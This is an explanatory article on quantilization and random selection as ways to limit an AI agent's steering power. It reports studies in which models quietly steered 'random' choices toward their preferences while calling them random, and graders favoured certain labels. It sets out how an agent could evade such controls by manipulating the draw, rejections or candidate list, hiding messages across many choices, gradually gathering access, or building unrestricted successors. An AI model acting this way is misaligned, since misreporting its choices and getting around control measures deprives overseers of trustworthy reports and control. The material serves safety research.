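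**The hidden part has an upper limit.** If I is never above some number c, then c − I is never negative, and it can play the part of the cost in the original derivation. Its average under D is at most c + k, so its average under the quantilizer is at most (c + k)/q. Rearranged, the quantilizer's average implicit reward is at least

−k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

With c = 0, this is the original guarantee, and the hidden loss is at most 10 when k = 1 and q = 0.1. Raising c to 5 increases the possible loss to 55, because large hidden benefits in D might nearly cancel out large hidden harms, and the quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits. The quantilizer still has the best guarantee available.

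Carey's example is a pinball video game in which a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely. The explicit reward is the in-game score, and the implicit reward is a penalty for time spent doing this. The penalty can only subtract, so c is zero.

If the hidden part, I, is never below −c but can be arbitrarily large, picking the top-scoring action guarantees at least that action's score minus c, and imitating D guarantees at least D's average score minus k. One of these two options always has the best guarantee, so the guarantee of a quantilizer with q strictly between 0 and 1 is never better than both.

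With the three approved replies as the base distribution, c = 3 and k = 0.5, the optimiser, which always sends the refund, guarantees 5, and imitation guarantees 5.22. The quantilizer with q = 0.4 sends only refunds and vouchers. In its worst case, both have a hidden loss of 3, and the reply with the new delivery date has a hidden benefit of about 1.2, which keeps the average under D within the limit. The quantilizer guarantees only 3.8, less than the optimiser, because it has the same hidden loss and a lower score.

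Carey's formal statement of this result, that no rule guarantees more than *either* figure, is slightly too strong. The proof arrives at a weighted average of the two, so it shows only that no rule can guarantee more than the larger. With c = 2, for example, always sending the refund guarantees 6, which is more than imitation's 5.22. The conclusion about quantilizers still holds after this correction.

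**If the hidden part has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has a guarantee.** Any other rule must make some action more likely than D does and some other action less likely. If the first action has an enormous hidden harm and the second an enormous hidden benefit, in amounts that cancel under D, the demonstrations remain adequate, but the new rule gets more of the harm and less of the benefit. The loss has no limit, whether the rule is a quantilizer with q = 0.99 or a more aggressive one.

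The argument also applies to the conditional draw, because an overseer who rejects any action departs from D and might be rejecting the one with the enormous benefit. Few people would refuse to have an overseer for that reason. A rejection usually gives some information about whether the action is good, and Carey's framework does not account for that information.

### Which case real tasks resemble

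The case with limited losses and unlimited gains might suit an agent in a closed environment that can do nothing worse than waste its budget. It is hard to defend for an agent with access to the outside world, whose mistakes might do harm far greater than any benefit it was supposed to produce.

An agent with broad freedom to act probably falls in the case with no limits, since small actions can have large consequences a long way off. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Suppose each ordinary action, through some long chain of events, is equally likely to turn out a million dollars better or a million dollars worse than doing nothing. D breaks even on average, but its expected harm, not counting the benefits, is $500,000. A 0.5-quantilizer could in principle pick only from the bad half and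 lose a million dollars every time. The 1/q limit still holds, but it is useless here because it allows that loss.

How much this matters depends on whether the score is related to those distant consequences. If it isn't, the quantilizer picks from the good and bad halves equally often, and the good and bad consequences cancel out on average, as they do under D. The danger comes from a very capable agent that can foresee the consequences and whose score happens to be higher for the bad ones.

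The original guarantee best fits narrower tasks, such as answering a complaint about a parcel, where no standard reply is likely to do enormous good that the score misses. To be worthwhile, quantilization also requires that doing moderately better than the demonstrators is enough, and that some fairly common actions score well above the average. Otherwise imitation is the better choice, because it is simpler and has a better guarantee.

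Losing hidden benefits may also be less serious than the theorems suggest. If people notice that a benefit has disappeared, they can switch the system off and add that benefit to the score. They can't do this for benefits they never knew about, but missing out on those seems easier to accept than causing a disaster. This argument is fairly persuasive when the loss is gradual and visible, but much weaker when the missing benefit is something like a safety check that matters once in ten years.

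The guarantee holds even if single actions can be arbitrarily harmful, as long as the average harm under D is small. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that the guarantee disappears unless each action's hidden harm has an upper limit. That isn't quite right, but without an upper limit nobody can check the average by sampling. An action that has a one in a billion chance under D and does a trillion dollars of damage adds $1,000 to the average, and would almost certainly never appear in a test.

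The derivation also assumes that an action does the same amount of harm whichever rule picks it. Suppose a school hires at random from the teachers whose pupils' test scores are in the top tenth. This works fairly well if only a few teachers drill their pupils for the test. Once teachers know the rule, many more may start drilling, and then the limit calculated from the old distribution no longer applies. Carey also points out that a real system has only a sample of demonstrations and a model trained on the best of them. The theorem covers the exact quantilizer, not this approximation.

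No rule has a better guarantee with so little information, so a designer who wants a stronger guarantee has to know or assume more. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes that the proxy is correlated with the true reward. Its method estimates how often the current policy takes each action in each situation, finds the worst reward function for that policy, and then adjusts the policy to do better against it. This process is guaranteed only to end at a policy that small changes cannot improve, which may not be the best policy overall.

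Limiting the agent's capabilities is another option. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy reward will cause a catastrophe, unless the proxy carries an astronomical number of bits of information about what people want. Such an agent would do better to ignore the proxy. But for any number of bits, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' Law. A quantilizer relies on a similar compromise, although q limits how far the choice can move from D rather than what the agent can do.

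### Targeted impact

Taylor's paper also describes a variant called "targeted-impact" quantilization. In MIRI's summary, the designer specifies a restricted domain in which the quantilizer has low impact, without requiring low impact overall. This is meant to capture a disproportionate share of the benefits of maximising. If it worked as a separate method, a higher score would require a smaller increase in the limit on harm.

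It isn't clear that Taylor's argument leads to a separate method. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reports that the argument ends with exactly the same condition as the one for ordinary quantilizers, so it seems to lead to the same algorithm. None of the replies to the post answers its question about where the improvement comes from.

Targeted impact may be a different way of using the same guarantee. The 1/q limit holds separately for every kind of harm. Suppose an assistant that handles deliveries works from a D in which one action in 100,000 alters payroll records, while changes to delivery dates are very common. With q = 0.01, the assistant alters payroll records at most once in 1,000 actions, but it can change delivery dates very differently from the way employees did. Its impact is low in one domain and possibly high in another under the same rule. On this reading, the designer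 can pick a D in which actions almost never affect the things that matter most, and then accept a smaller q than would otherwise be safe, though each halving of q still doubles the limit.

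## How much steering remains, in one choice and over many

If an outside party makes the conditional draw, the agent's goal has no effect on which approved action is chosen, so the agent has zero bits of steering. A quantilizer allows some steering when its ranking reflects the agent's goal. It draws only from the best fraction q of the distribution, which is equivalent to halving the distribution log₂(1/q) times, so a 0.1-quantilizer leaves the agent up to 3.3 bits per choice.

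Yudkowsky's measure gives higher figures because it also counts luck. With many possible actions, a random draw that ignores the agent's ranking still scores 1.44 bits on average, because some draws land near the top by chance. A random draw from the top tenth averages 4.76 bits. The ranking adds the difference of 3.32 bits, which is log₂(1/q) with q = 1/10.

A small q may not restrict the agent at all. In the month of ten purchases, the agent favoured Dogwood, one of eight equally likely suppliers. Dogwood's 1/8 share of the distribution is larger than 0.1, so a 0.1-quantilizer that ranks by the agent's preference picks it every time, and the agent keeps all 30 bits of steering. At q = 0.5 the agent has one bit per purchase, and Dogwood's chance of each order rises only from 1/8 to 1/4. Dogwood then gets at least half the orders in about one month in 13, compared with one in 225 under the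 conditional draw.

### An optimiser with a short output

A 2021 post by the user itaibn0, listed on LessWrong's *Quantilization* page, equates a quantilizer with an optimiser whose output is limited. Suppose a perfect optimiser can find the best plan for any goal, but can only send n bits to a machine that carries out the plan those bits describe. According to the post, this optimiser performs about as well as a quantilizer with q = 1/2ⁿ, give or take a fixed number of bits.

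The quantilizer does at least as well as the optimiser if every plan that n bits can describe has a base probability of at least 1/2ⁿ. The optimiser picks the best of those plans. That plan and all the plans that score at least as well make up at least 1/2ⁿ of D, so every plan in the quantilizer's slice is at least as good as the optimiser's choice.

For the other half, suppose the optimiser and the machine share a long numbered list of random draws from D. With q = 1/1,024, the first plan good enough for the quantilizer's slice appears at position 1,024 on average. The optimiser finds it and sends its number. Ten bits can number 1,024 plans, and a list of that length includes a good enough plan 63% of the time. Thirteen bits can number 8,192, which raises the figure to 99.97%. The two can also replace the list with a short program that generates pseudo-random draws. This is best-of-n again,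 since the optimiser takes the best of 2ⁿ draws.

The first half works if each extra bit of description halves a plan's probability, give or take a constant factor. This would be true if D generated plans from coin flips in a language where each plan marks its own end, so that later flips make no difference. It could also be true because of how the world works. If a random plan starts by typing a short program into a computer and then shutting everything else down, the rest of the plan doesn't matter.

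Under some choices of D, an action can be short to describe but rare. "Wire the company's savings to this account" is a short instruction, but careful employees almost never act on it. If D is based on their records, the argument needs a language that gives common actions short names and rare ones long names. An action with a probability of one in 1,024 gets a ten-bit name, and one with a probability of one in a billion gets a name of about 30 bits, which is too long for an optimiser limited to ten bits.

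The post concludes that quantilizers are a failure, because people had already considered controlling an AI by restricting its output and found the idea unsatisfactory. But how safe a short output is depends on what its bits can refer to. One reply gives the example of a coffee-making robot. If D consists of random motor commands, almost every draw leaves the robot twitching on the floor, and finding anything useful takes an extremely small q. If D instead imitates people who operate the robot by joystick and succeed half the time, a 0.25-quantilizer should succeed nearly every time. This is equivalent to a superintelligence that can send two bits, which can only select among things a person might have done.

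The cap on harm from best-of-n also applies here, as long as the list comes from a trusted D and not from the optimiser.

A small budget isn't safe in itself, though. The toy model in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes a method that can shift the base distribution only along one feature and by a limited amount. The method raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.60 with one flawed proxy score. With another, whose error involved outputs that were already common, it lowered the true reward to 0.04 while raising the proxy reward to 0.87.

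The equivalence also doesn't cover what else happens inside the machine. A program that searches hard for the best ten bits might affect the world through the search itself. For example, repeatedly reading the same rows of memory can flip bits in neighbouring rows. A simple sampling program has much less opportunity to cause such side effects.

### A thousand choices

The bits add up across choices. A thousand choices at q = 0.1 leave the agent up to 3,322 bits, enough for a hidden message of 664 letters at five bits each. Under the conditional draw, the total stays at zero for any number of choices.

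The risk of harm accumulates over many actions even when the agent has no influence over which ones are chosen. In the earlier example, each conditional draw had a 0.0005 chance of undetected harm. Over 1,000 independent draws, the chance of at least one such harm is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 39%. If a 0.1-quantilizer raises the chance per action to its maximum of 0.005, the chance of at least one harm rises to 99%. The expected number of harms rises from 0.5 to 5, so it stays within the tenfold limit.

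An agent looking for a harmful action would also have a 39% chance of finding one among 1,000 approved draws. Executing all the draws is therefore as likely to result in a harmful action as letting an adversary choose one. If a single action can cause the harm, random selection gives little protection once the number of actions is large compared with how rare the harm is.

Only a better base distribution or a better overseer can remedy this kind of harm. To keep the chance of an undetected harm below 1% over 1,000 conditional draws, the chance per draw has to be about 0.00001. With an approval rate of 0.2, D could produce such a harm only once in 500,000 draws, instead of once in 10,000. With a 0.1-quantilizer, the limit would be once in five million.

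These calculations assume the draws are independent. Suppose instead that a flaw affects only one run in a hundred, and that 5% of actions are harmful in that run. The average per action is still 0.0005, but the chance that a run of 1,000 actions includes any harm drops to 1%. But the affected run would have about 50 harms, so the expected number of harms per run is the same. Which pattern is worse depends on whether people would notice the trouble and stop the run.

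### Harm that takes several choices

Suppose a fraud requires three steps: adding a new supplier on Monday, raising its spending limit on Tuesday, and approving its invoice on Wednesday. The overseer would accept each step, and each has a 1% chance under the conditional draw. If the draws are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise each step's chance to at most 10%, so the chance of the fraud is at most one in a thousand. An agent that can propose any action it chooses can complete the fraud every time.

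| Particular choices needed | Conditional draw | 0.1-quantilizer | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | up to 1 in 10 | certain |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | up to 1 in 100 | certain |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | up to 1 in 1,000 | certain |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | up to 1 in 100,000 | certain |

Each added step makes the harm a hundred times less likely under the conditional draw but only ten times less likely under the quantilizer. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer would give no protection, because it could choose each step with certainty.

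The figures are also for a single attempt. If the fraud works whenever its three steps fall on consecutive days, a run of 1,000 daily actions has 998 possible starting days. The conditional draw then completes the fraud in about 0.1% of runs, and the quantilizer in up to 63%. The conditional draw's rate is low because the steps must fall on consecutive days. If they only have to happen in the right order, with any number of days between them, even the conditional draw completes the fraud in 99.7% of runs.

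The draws may not be independent. A language model that serves as D usually sees its own earlier actions, so after adding a suspicious supplier, it may keep acting like someone who would do that. Suppose the first step has a 1% chance, and the second and third each have a 50% chance once the previous one has happened. The conditional draw then leads to fraud once in 400 attempts, and a 0.1-quantilizer up to once in ten.

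Random selection therefore works best against harms that need several uncommon choices at particular moments, when those choices are nearly independent under D. Spelling out a hidden message is one example, because almost every letter has to be right. Random selection works poorly against harms that need only one bad action, or that can build up from actions in any order. It also doesn't correct a bias already in the base distribution. If employees gave too many orders to Alder, a system that draws from their records will too.

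### Drawing whole plans

According to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Much of the problem is that the increases in probability multiply across actions. If a system quantilizes each of 1,000 actions at q = 0.1, it can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as under D, so the original limit on harm doesn't cover harms that depend on the sequence. For harms that only add up across actions, the limit is still ten times the total expected under D.

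One alternative is to quantilize once, over complete plans. The next table compares the two methods for 1,000 actions, with the conditional draw as the base distribution. It assumes that each action's score varies independently and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point.

| | Quantilize each action, q = 0.1 | Quantilize the whole plan, q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits left to the ranking | up to 3,322 | up to 3.3 |
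| At least one undetected harm (39% with no ranking) | up to 99% | up to 100% |
| The three-step fraud, one attempt | up to 1 in 1,000 | up to 1 in 100,000 |
| Average gain in total score | 1,755 points | 55 points |

Drawing whole plans protects far better against the fraud but no better against single harmful actions, because about 39% of plans contain at least one such action and those plans could fill the entire top tenth. It also gives up most of the benefit, because the good and bad scores within a long plan largely cancel out, leaving the best tenth of plans only slightly better than the rest. Recovering the full 1,755 points by choosing among whole plans would take about 2,200 bits of selection, and no system could draw enough candidates to do this directly.

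Approval is harder for whole plans as well. If the overseer accepts a fifth of single actions and judges each step of a plan the same way, it accepts only about one ten-step plan in ten million. A fixed plan also can't respond to what happens along the way. To allow for that, the system would have to draw a *policy*, a rule that gives an action, or probabilities for several actions, in every situation that might arise. An overseer would find a policy much harder to read than a list of purchases.

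A compromise is to divide the work into short tasks and draw one plan at random for each. At q = 0.1, a hundred plans of ten actions each leave up to 332 bits of steering. A three-step harm within one task becomes at most ten times as likely as under the base distribution, but one whose steps are spread over three tasks can become a thousand times as likely. The compromise therefore works best when each task leaves little for a later task to build on.

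### Limiting time instead of choices

The limit can also apply to how much time an agent spends in each situation, instead of to individual actions or whole plans. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2018) worked out this version in *Computing an exact quantilal policy* and a companion post. It uses a finite *Markov decision process*, a standard model of decisions over time. The model has a finite number of states, and the agent's action in each state determines the probabilities of the next one. Each state gives a known reward, and later rewards count for less, typically by a constant fraction per step (geometric discounting).

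The base distribution becomes a reference policy, such as the behaviour of careful employees. Each state now has a hidden cost, which replaces the hidden cost in the original guarantee, and the total cost of a run is the discounted sum of the costs of the states the agent passes through. As before, the total averages at most k under the reference policy.

For a single choice, the guarantee was the average score minus tk. The same formula holds here for the average reward, except that t is now the largest factor by which the new policy increases the share of time spent in any state. A policy with the best guarantee is called *quantilal*. Its factor t applies to the whole run, so it doesn't multiply with every step.

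An agent can't freely choose how much time it spends in each state, so a quantilal policy isn't generally equivalent to drawing from the top slice of a ranked list. Suppose employees spend one hour in 50 at a productive depot and one hour in 50 driving there, and every hour at the depot requires an hour's drive. An agent that maximizes its depot hours spends half its time at the depot and half on the road. Both shares are 25 times the employees', and the hidden harm might come from the driving.

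Under geometric discounting, at least one quantilal policy depends only on the current state. The same is true of ordinary optimal policies, but a quantilal policy often has to randomise, which an optimal policy never needs to do. If the reference policy is fixed and also depends only on the current state, the guarantee approaches a definite value as the distant future is discounted less.

The companion post gives an algorithm based on linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. It computes the guarantee exactly and approximates a quantilal policy to any desired precision, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Kosoy then proved that an exact quantilal policy can also be computed in polynomial time. So quantilization over many steps is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation in the same model.

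The assumption about costs is the main weakness. Reading payroll records may be harmless, and so may emailing an outside address, but doing the first and then the second could leak everybody's salary. No cost attached to either action alone can represent this. The designer could add a state for "writing an outside email after reading payroll", and the leak would then be at most t times as frequent as under the reference policy, however many steps it takes. But this requires knowing which combinations matter. Recording 20 yes-or-no facts about the past also multiplies the number of states by about a million, so an algorithm that runs in polynomial time in the number of states may still be too slow.

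A limit on average time can also allow concentrated use. If employees have the payroll system open 0.1% of the time and t is 10, the agent may have it open 1% of the time. Ignoring discounting, that is ten steps in 1,000, and the agent could take all ten in a row. A limit on total departure from D has a similar problem, since an agent can use up the whole allowance early.

### Randomness against a corrupted reward

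In Kosoy's model, the known reward is correct but incomplete. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied agents whose observed reward is wrong in some states. In one of their examples, a program playing a boat racing game learned to get a high score by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race.

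The basic quantilizing agent first wanders until it has visited every state. It then picks uniformly at random among the states with an observed reward of at least δ, on a scale from zero to one, and stays in the one it picked. The base distribution is uniform over states. Because δ is an absolute standard, the rule resembles the conditional draw more than a quantilizer that keeps the top 10%.

If the true rewards are spread out enough, at least a share 1 − δ of all states meets the standard. Let x be the share of states with a corrupted reward. In the worst case, every corrupted state is on the list and is really worth nothing, so the chance of picking one is at most x/(1 − δ). The other states on the list are worth at least δ, and the average true reward is therefore at least

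δ × (1 − x/(1 − δ)).

The best choice is δ = 1 − √x, which gives (1 − √x)². The agent then falls short of the best possible reward by at most 0.06 if 0.1% of states are corrupted, 0.19 if 1% are, and 0.53 if 10% are. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximises the observed reward can lose almost all of the best possible reward, because it goes to a corrupted state whenever that state looks best.

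Random selection helps because corrupted states tend to be the ones an optimiser prefers. Everitt and colleagues point out that it would achieve nothing if corrupted states were scattered at random.

The outcome also depends on what the agent draws from. In another example, one action leads to a good state with an observed reward just below 1, and all the other actions lead to a single corrupted state with an observed reward of 1. With 100 actions, a uniform draw over actions leads to the corrupted state 99% of the time, while a uniform draw over the two states leads there half the time. For this reason, ε-greedy and softmax, two common ways of adding randomness to a learning agent, fail here. ε-greedy usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. Softmax is exponential weighting with a uniform base distribution.

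Drawing at random from high-reward policies has the same problem. Hundreds of them may get all their reward from one corrupted state by different routes, and the draw will probably pick one of these. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the candidate policies to get their reward from separate sets of states, and favour policies whose reward comes from many states. They consider this general agent impractical because it would have to estimate the value of every policy. Its guarantee is also weak when the agent has to spend much of its time travelling between good states.

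The experiment ran the basic agent in a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupted tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9, and the remaining tiles had 0.1. The table gives the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps. Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action from experience, used the ε-greedy rule. The last row shows the true reward that choosing evenly at random among the goal tiles and the corrupted tile would give on average.

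| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Even draw | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

With two or four goal tiles, the quantilizing agents come fairly close to an even draw and do far better than the others. With one goal tile, the two higher thresholds fall far short, although all three thresholds admit the same two tiles. Results also vary widely between runs, with standard deviations of up to 0.45, because an agent that settles on the corrupted tile gets almost nothing. The guarantee doesn't apply to this grid, where most tiles have a low reward, so the experiment illustrates the idea more than it tests the theorem.

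In the boat race, the circling strategy scored only about 20% more than a winning one. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a quantilizing agent could give up roughly that much observed reward and choose from a large range of winning strategies. This is plausible if winning strategies greatly outnumber circling ones in the distribution the agent draws from.

### Whether quantilizers still seek power

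A common worry is that capable agents will seek power by staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping their options open, because these help with almost any goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that an agent doesn't have to maximise anything to have this tendency, and the result covers quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

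They illustrate the idea with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man turns left, a ghost kills him. If he turns right, he can then eat either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so a Pac-Man who maximises utility stays alive in two thirds of the assignments.

A decision rule is *retargetable* toward survival if, whenever it favours death, swapping some of the utilities makes it favour survival. If n distinct swaps do this in every such case, then across all rearrangements of any set of utilities, the rule favours survival at least n times as often as death. This is the sense of "most" settings in the theorem. Turner (2022) adds in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the proportion increases with the amount of power at stake.

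Suppose 1,000 different outcomes are possible only if an agent stays switched on, and one outcome follows if it lets people switch it off. A uniform draw over the outcomes keeps the agent on more than 99.9% of the time. The agent doesn't rank the outcomes and has no bits of steering, so its tendency to stay on comes entirely from the base distribution. A uniform draw over button presses would behave quite differently. In a game of Pac-Man, for example, it would probably get Pac-Man eaten within seconds.

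The theorem may not apply if D is based on careful people. Because of the 1/q cap, if power-seeking plans make up less than q/2 of D, the quantilizer picks one less than half the time, so no rearrangement of the scores makes it favour them. If D contains one such plan in 10,000 and q is 0.1, the chance of picking one is at most one in 1,000. These numbers illustrate MIRI's answer that an agent is less likely to seize resources if doing so is bizarre under its base distribution.

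That answer works well for a seizure of power in a single action, but less well for a gradual one. An office assistant might ask for access to one more system, as employees do in perhaps 1% of their actions, and each request might be reasonable. Over 1,000 actions, the conditional draw makes about ten requests and a 0.1-quantilizer up to 100. By the end, the agent may have access that no employee has ever had, without taking any action that is unusual under D. Overseers would miss this if they looked at each request separately, but might notice it if they counted the requests.

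The theorem also doesn't show how likely a real agent is to seek power, because it counts rearrangements of utilities, and designers don't choose utilities by rearranging them at random. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far such theorems bear on the likelihood that AI will soon pose an existential risk. For quantilizers, the theorem is most useful as a warning against a uniform base distribution over outcomes.

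### Successors that do not quantilize

An agent that writes software may also build other agents. A quantilizer has no special reason to make them quantilizers, or to preserve its own random selection if it can edit its code, because the random draw is part of how it chooses actions and doesn't count toward their scores. A successor that always takes the top-scoring action would usually score better, so a plan to build one is likely to rank near the top.

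MIRI replies that such a plan is unlikely if it is rare in D. But the risk grows over many decisions. Suppose one decision in 100,000 under D hands control to an unrestricted maximiser. Over 1,000 decisions, this happens in about 1% of runs that draw from D, up to almost 10% of runs with a 0.1-quantilizer, and up to 63% with a 0.01-quantilizer. The true rates are more likely to be near these limits than they are for most harms, because the dangerous action scores highly.

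The act may not be very rare, either. Programmers start other programs, train models and assign work to AI agents as part of their jobs, so a D built from their records contains plenty of delegation. The unusual part would be some detail of the program, which an overseer may not be able to see.

Limiting the number of bits isn't enough to limit an agent's steering, because the bits measure only the agent's own choice. Picking one script out of 32 takes five bits, but nothing limits how hard the script optimises once it is running. The bounded-output argument allows for this case, since one of its short plans is to walk to a computer and type in a program.

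The overseer can address part of the problem by rejecting any action that starts a new agent, unless that agent's actions will go through the same random draw and review. This would also rule out a good deal of useful automation. The rule turns the successor problem into one of approval, so it works only as well as the overseer can recognise an agent in code.

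## Who makes the random draw and who writes the list

The conditional draw gives the agent zero bits of steering only if the draw is truly random and the agent has no part in it. The simplest implementation is to show the agent the approved actions and tell it to pick one at random, which could break both conditions.

### Telling a model to pick at random

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) tested this instruction in *Value Leakage*. They listed 100 weekend activities for friends in Los Angeles, from a hike in a state park to a hunting trip, and asked each model 20 times how much it liked each one, on a scale from 0 to 100. Then, in separate conversations, a group of friends who couldn't agree asked the model to choose between two of the activities completely at random. The test covered 10,000 pairs.

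A model that followed the instruction would pick liked activities no more often than disliked ones. The table shows the correlation between a model's average score for an activity and how often the model picked it. Some models had no tools, some could look up the current time to a millionth of a second, and some could call a function that flipped a fair coin.

| Model and reasoning effort | No tools | Clock | Coin |
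|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, extra high | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 0.61 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, extra high | 0.46 | −0.24 | −0.10 |

With 100 activities, a correlation within about 0.2 of zero is consistent with no bias, so the coin removed any clear sign of bias. GPT-5.5 used the clock every time and still favoured what it liked, often because it chose the rule after seeing the time. The clock should have worked as well as the coin, since a model only has to decide that an even last digit means option 1 before it looks. Claude Opus 4.7 also chose its rule after seeing the time when deciding between climbing Mount Baldy, which it rated 73, and bottle service at a nightclub, which it rated 20.5. In one run it used an even number to mean the mountain. In another, where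 that rule would have picked the nightclub, it used a different rule that picked the mountain. Occasionally a model set a rule in advance and changed it after an unwelcome result.

A model that can choose between several rules after seeing the number is effectively getting several draws. With two unrelated rules, at least one will give the model's preferred option 75% of the time, and with four, 94%. A coin is harder to abuse because nearly everybody expects heads to mean option 1.

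The models' replies mostly presented their picks as random and almost never mentioned that a preference had played a part, so the friends would rarely have found out. In many cases, the summarised reasoning showed a model deliberately choosing one activity, while its reply suggested that the choice was random.

The motive may have been benign. A model might avoid the hunting trip because it thinks the trip is bad for the user, so Betley and colleagues also collected scores for how good each activity would be for the user's welfare. These scores were closely related to the scores for the model's own liking. With no tools, liking was the better predictor for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, welfare was the better predictor for Claude Opus 4.8, and both mattered for GPT-5.5. A model that quietly overrides a random choice for the user's good is still steering, so this distinction has limited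 importance for an overseer.

Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their maximum reasoning effort, so not every model fails. But this test can only detect preferences that a model states when asked. An agent with an undisclosed goal could have a correlation of zero and still steer toward that goal.

### Models that cannot draw

Models also fail at random choice when they have no apparent stake in the result. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, mostly used GPT-4o, a fairly old model. It answered 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 37 in 52% of calls when told not to pick 42. Its coin flips came up heads 85% of the time. When asked to produce A with probability 70% and B with 30%, it produced A in all 200 calls, although it could write down the split correctly.

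Training models to follow instructions seems to make this worse. Jang and colleagues measured how much probability one open model, OLMo-2, put in the wrong place at each stage of its training. The share rose at every stage, from 24% for the base model to 44% at the end.

A habit of saying 42 when asked for a random number doesn't serve any goal of the agent's, but somebody else can exploit it. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. If a model did this, an attacker who knew the inspection rates and attacked the least-inspected server would succeed 75% of the time. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the attacker would succeed 99.9% of the time, because the model almost never inspected one of the servers. The bias can also depend on the order of the options. One model asked to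 choose evenly among left, right, up, down and fire preferred "up", but leaned towards "left" and "right" when the list began with "up". Whoever orders the list could use this to influence the result.

A model's statement that it chose at random is weak evidence that it did. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), two models taking tests of social bias sometimes wrote that they had picked an answer at random. Depending on the model and the test, 65% to 98% of those answers favoured a particular target, whereas random picks would have done so about half the time.

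### Bringing the randomness from outside

A capable model can turn a random number it is given into a fair choice. Gu and colleagues gave a model the number 0.639 and a list of seven colours. It multiplied the number by seven, got 4.47, and correctly chose the fifth colour. On tests like this, models with as few as four billion parameters made choices statistically indistinguishable from uniform ones.

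The random number has to come from outside the model. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to write random 16-character strings as seeds, the starting values from which a program computes random-looking numbers. Every model used some characters, such as # and @, far too often. Letting the model run code doesn't fully solve the problem. Gemini models wrote code that called a standard random number function, but the results repeated, apparently because the sandbox started each run from the same seed. Telling the models to use the current time as a seed helped when they did so, but calls made at nearly the same moment could still get related numbers.

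Leaving the agent out of the draw is simpler. A program can fix the order of the list and the rule for matching a number to an entry, then draw the number and record the result. It should also block any redraw that has no recorded reason. If an agent favours one of eight suppliers and can discard results it dislikes, the chance that its favourite comes up at least once is 49% in five draws and 74% in ten.

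### Proposing, judging and drawing

Ensuring that the draw is random removes one way to steer, but selecting an action also requires proposing the candidates and judging which are acceptable. An agent that does any one of these three jobs, including making the draw, can regain all the steering power that random selection was meant to remove.

The table covers a single order in the example of the office assistant that favours Dogwood, one of eight equally likely suppliers that a fair overseer would approve.

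| What the agent controls | What it does | Dogwood's chance | What a reviewer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 12.5% | |
| The draw | Names Dogwood and calls the choice random | 100% | Nothing unusual |
| The judging | Rejects the other seven suppliers | 100% | Seven rejections on average |
| The list | Writes eight Dogwood orders with different pack sizes | 100% | Only one supplier on the list |
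| The list, one entry per supplier | Lists Dogwood and two others | 33% | A short list |

Steering through the draw is the hardest kind to notice in a single order but also the easiest to prevent, because a few lines of code can make the draw instead of the agent.

An agent that judges each draw can be sure of getting its favourite only if the program keeps drawing until it turns up, so a limit on draws limits the agent's steering. With at most three draws per order, Dogwood's chance falls from 100% to 33%. For an action that turns up once in 10,000 draws, a limit of 100 draws holds the chance to about 1%. Somebody can also check a sample of the agent's rejections.

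Judges may favour some candidates without any plan to steer. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers and asked them to pick the best of four for each question. The same model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to different models. On questions about mathematical proofs, a grader built on Claude picked answers labelled as the work of an older Claude model 37% of the time and those labelled as the work of a rival OpenAI model 26% of the time. An unbiased grader would pick each label about 25% of the time. The difference may partly reflect a belief about which model is better. In 1,500 grading runs, the graders never mentioned in their visible text that the labels might have affected them. A strict instruction to load only the questions and answers removed the bias, and a program could remove the labels before the grader sees the file.

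### An honest die and a chosen list

Writing the list is the hardest job to take away from an agent, because people often want an agent to think of good options. If an agent lists eight actions and one has a flaw that the overseer can't see, a fair die has a 1 in 8 chance of picking it. That is 250 times the chance of undetected harm under the conditional draw in the earlier example, which was 1 in 2,000. If all eight actions are flawed, any roll of the die picks a flawed one.

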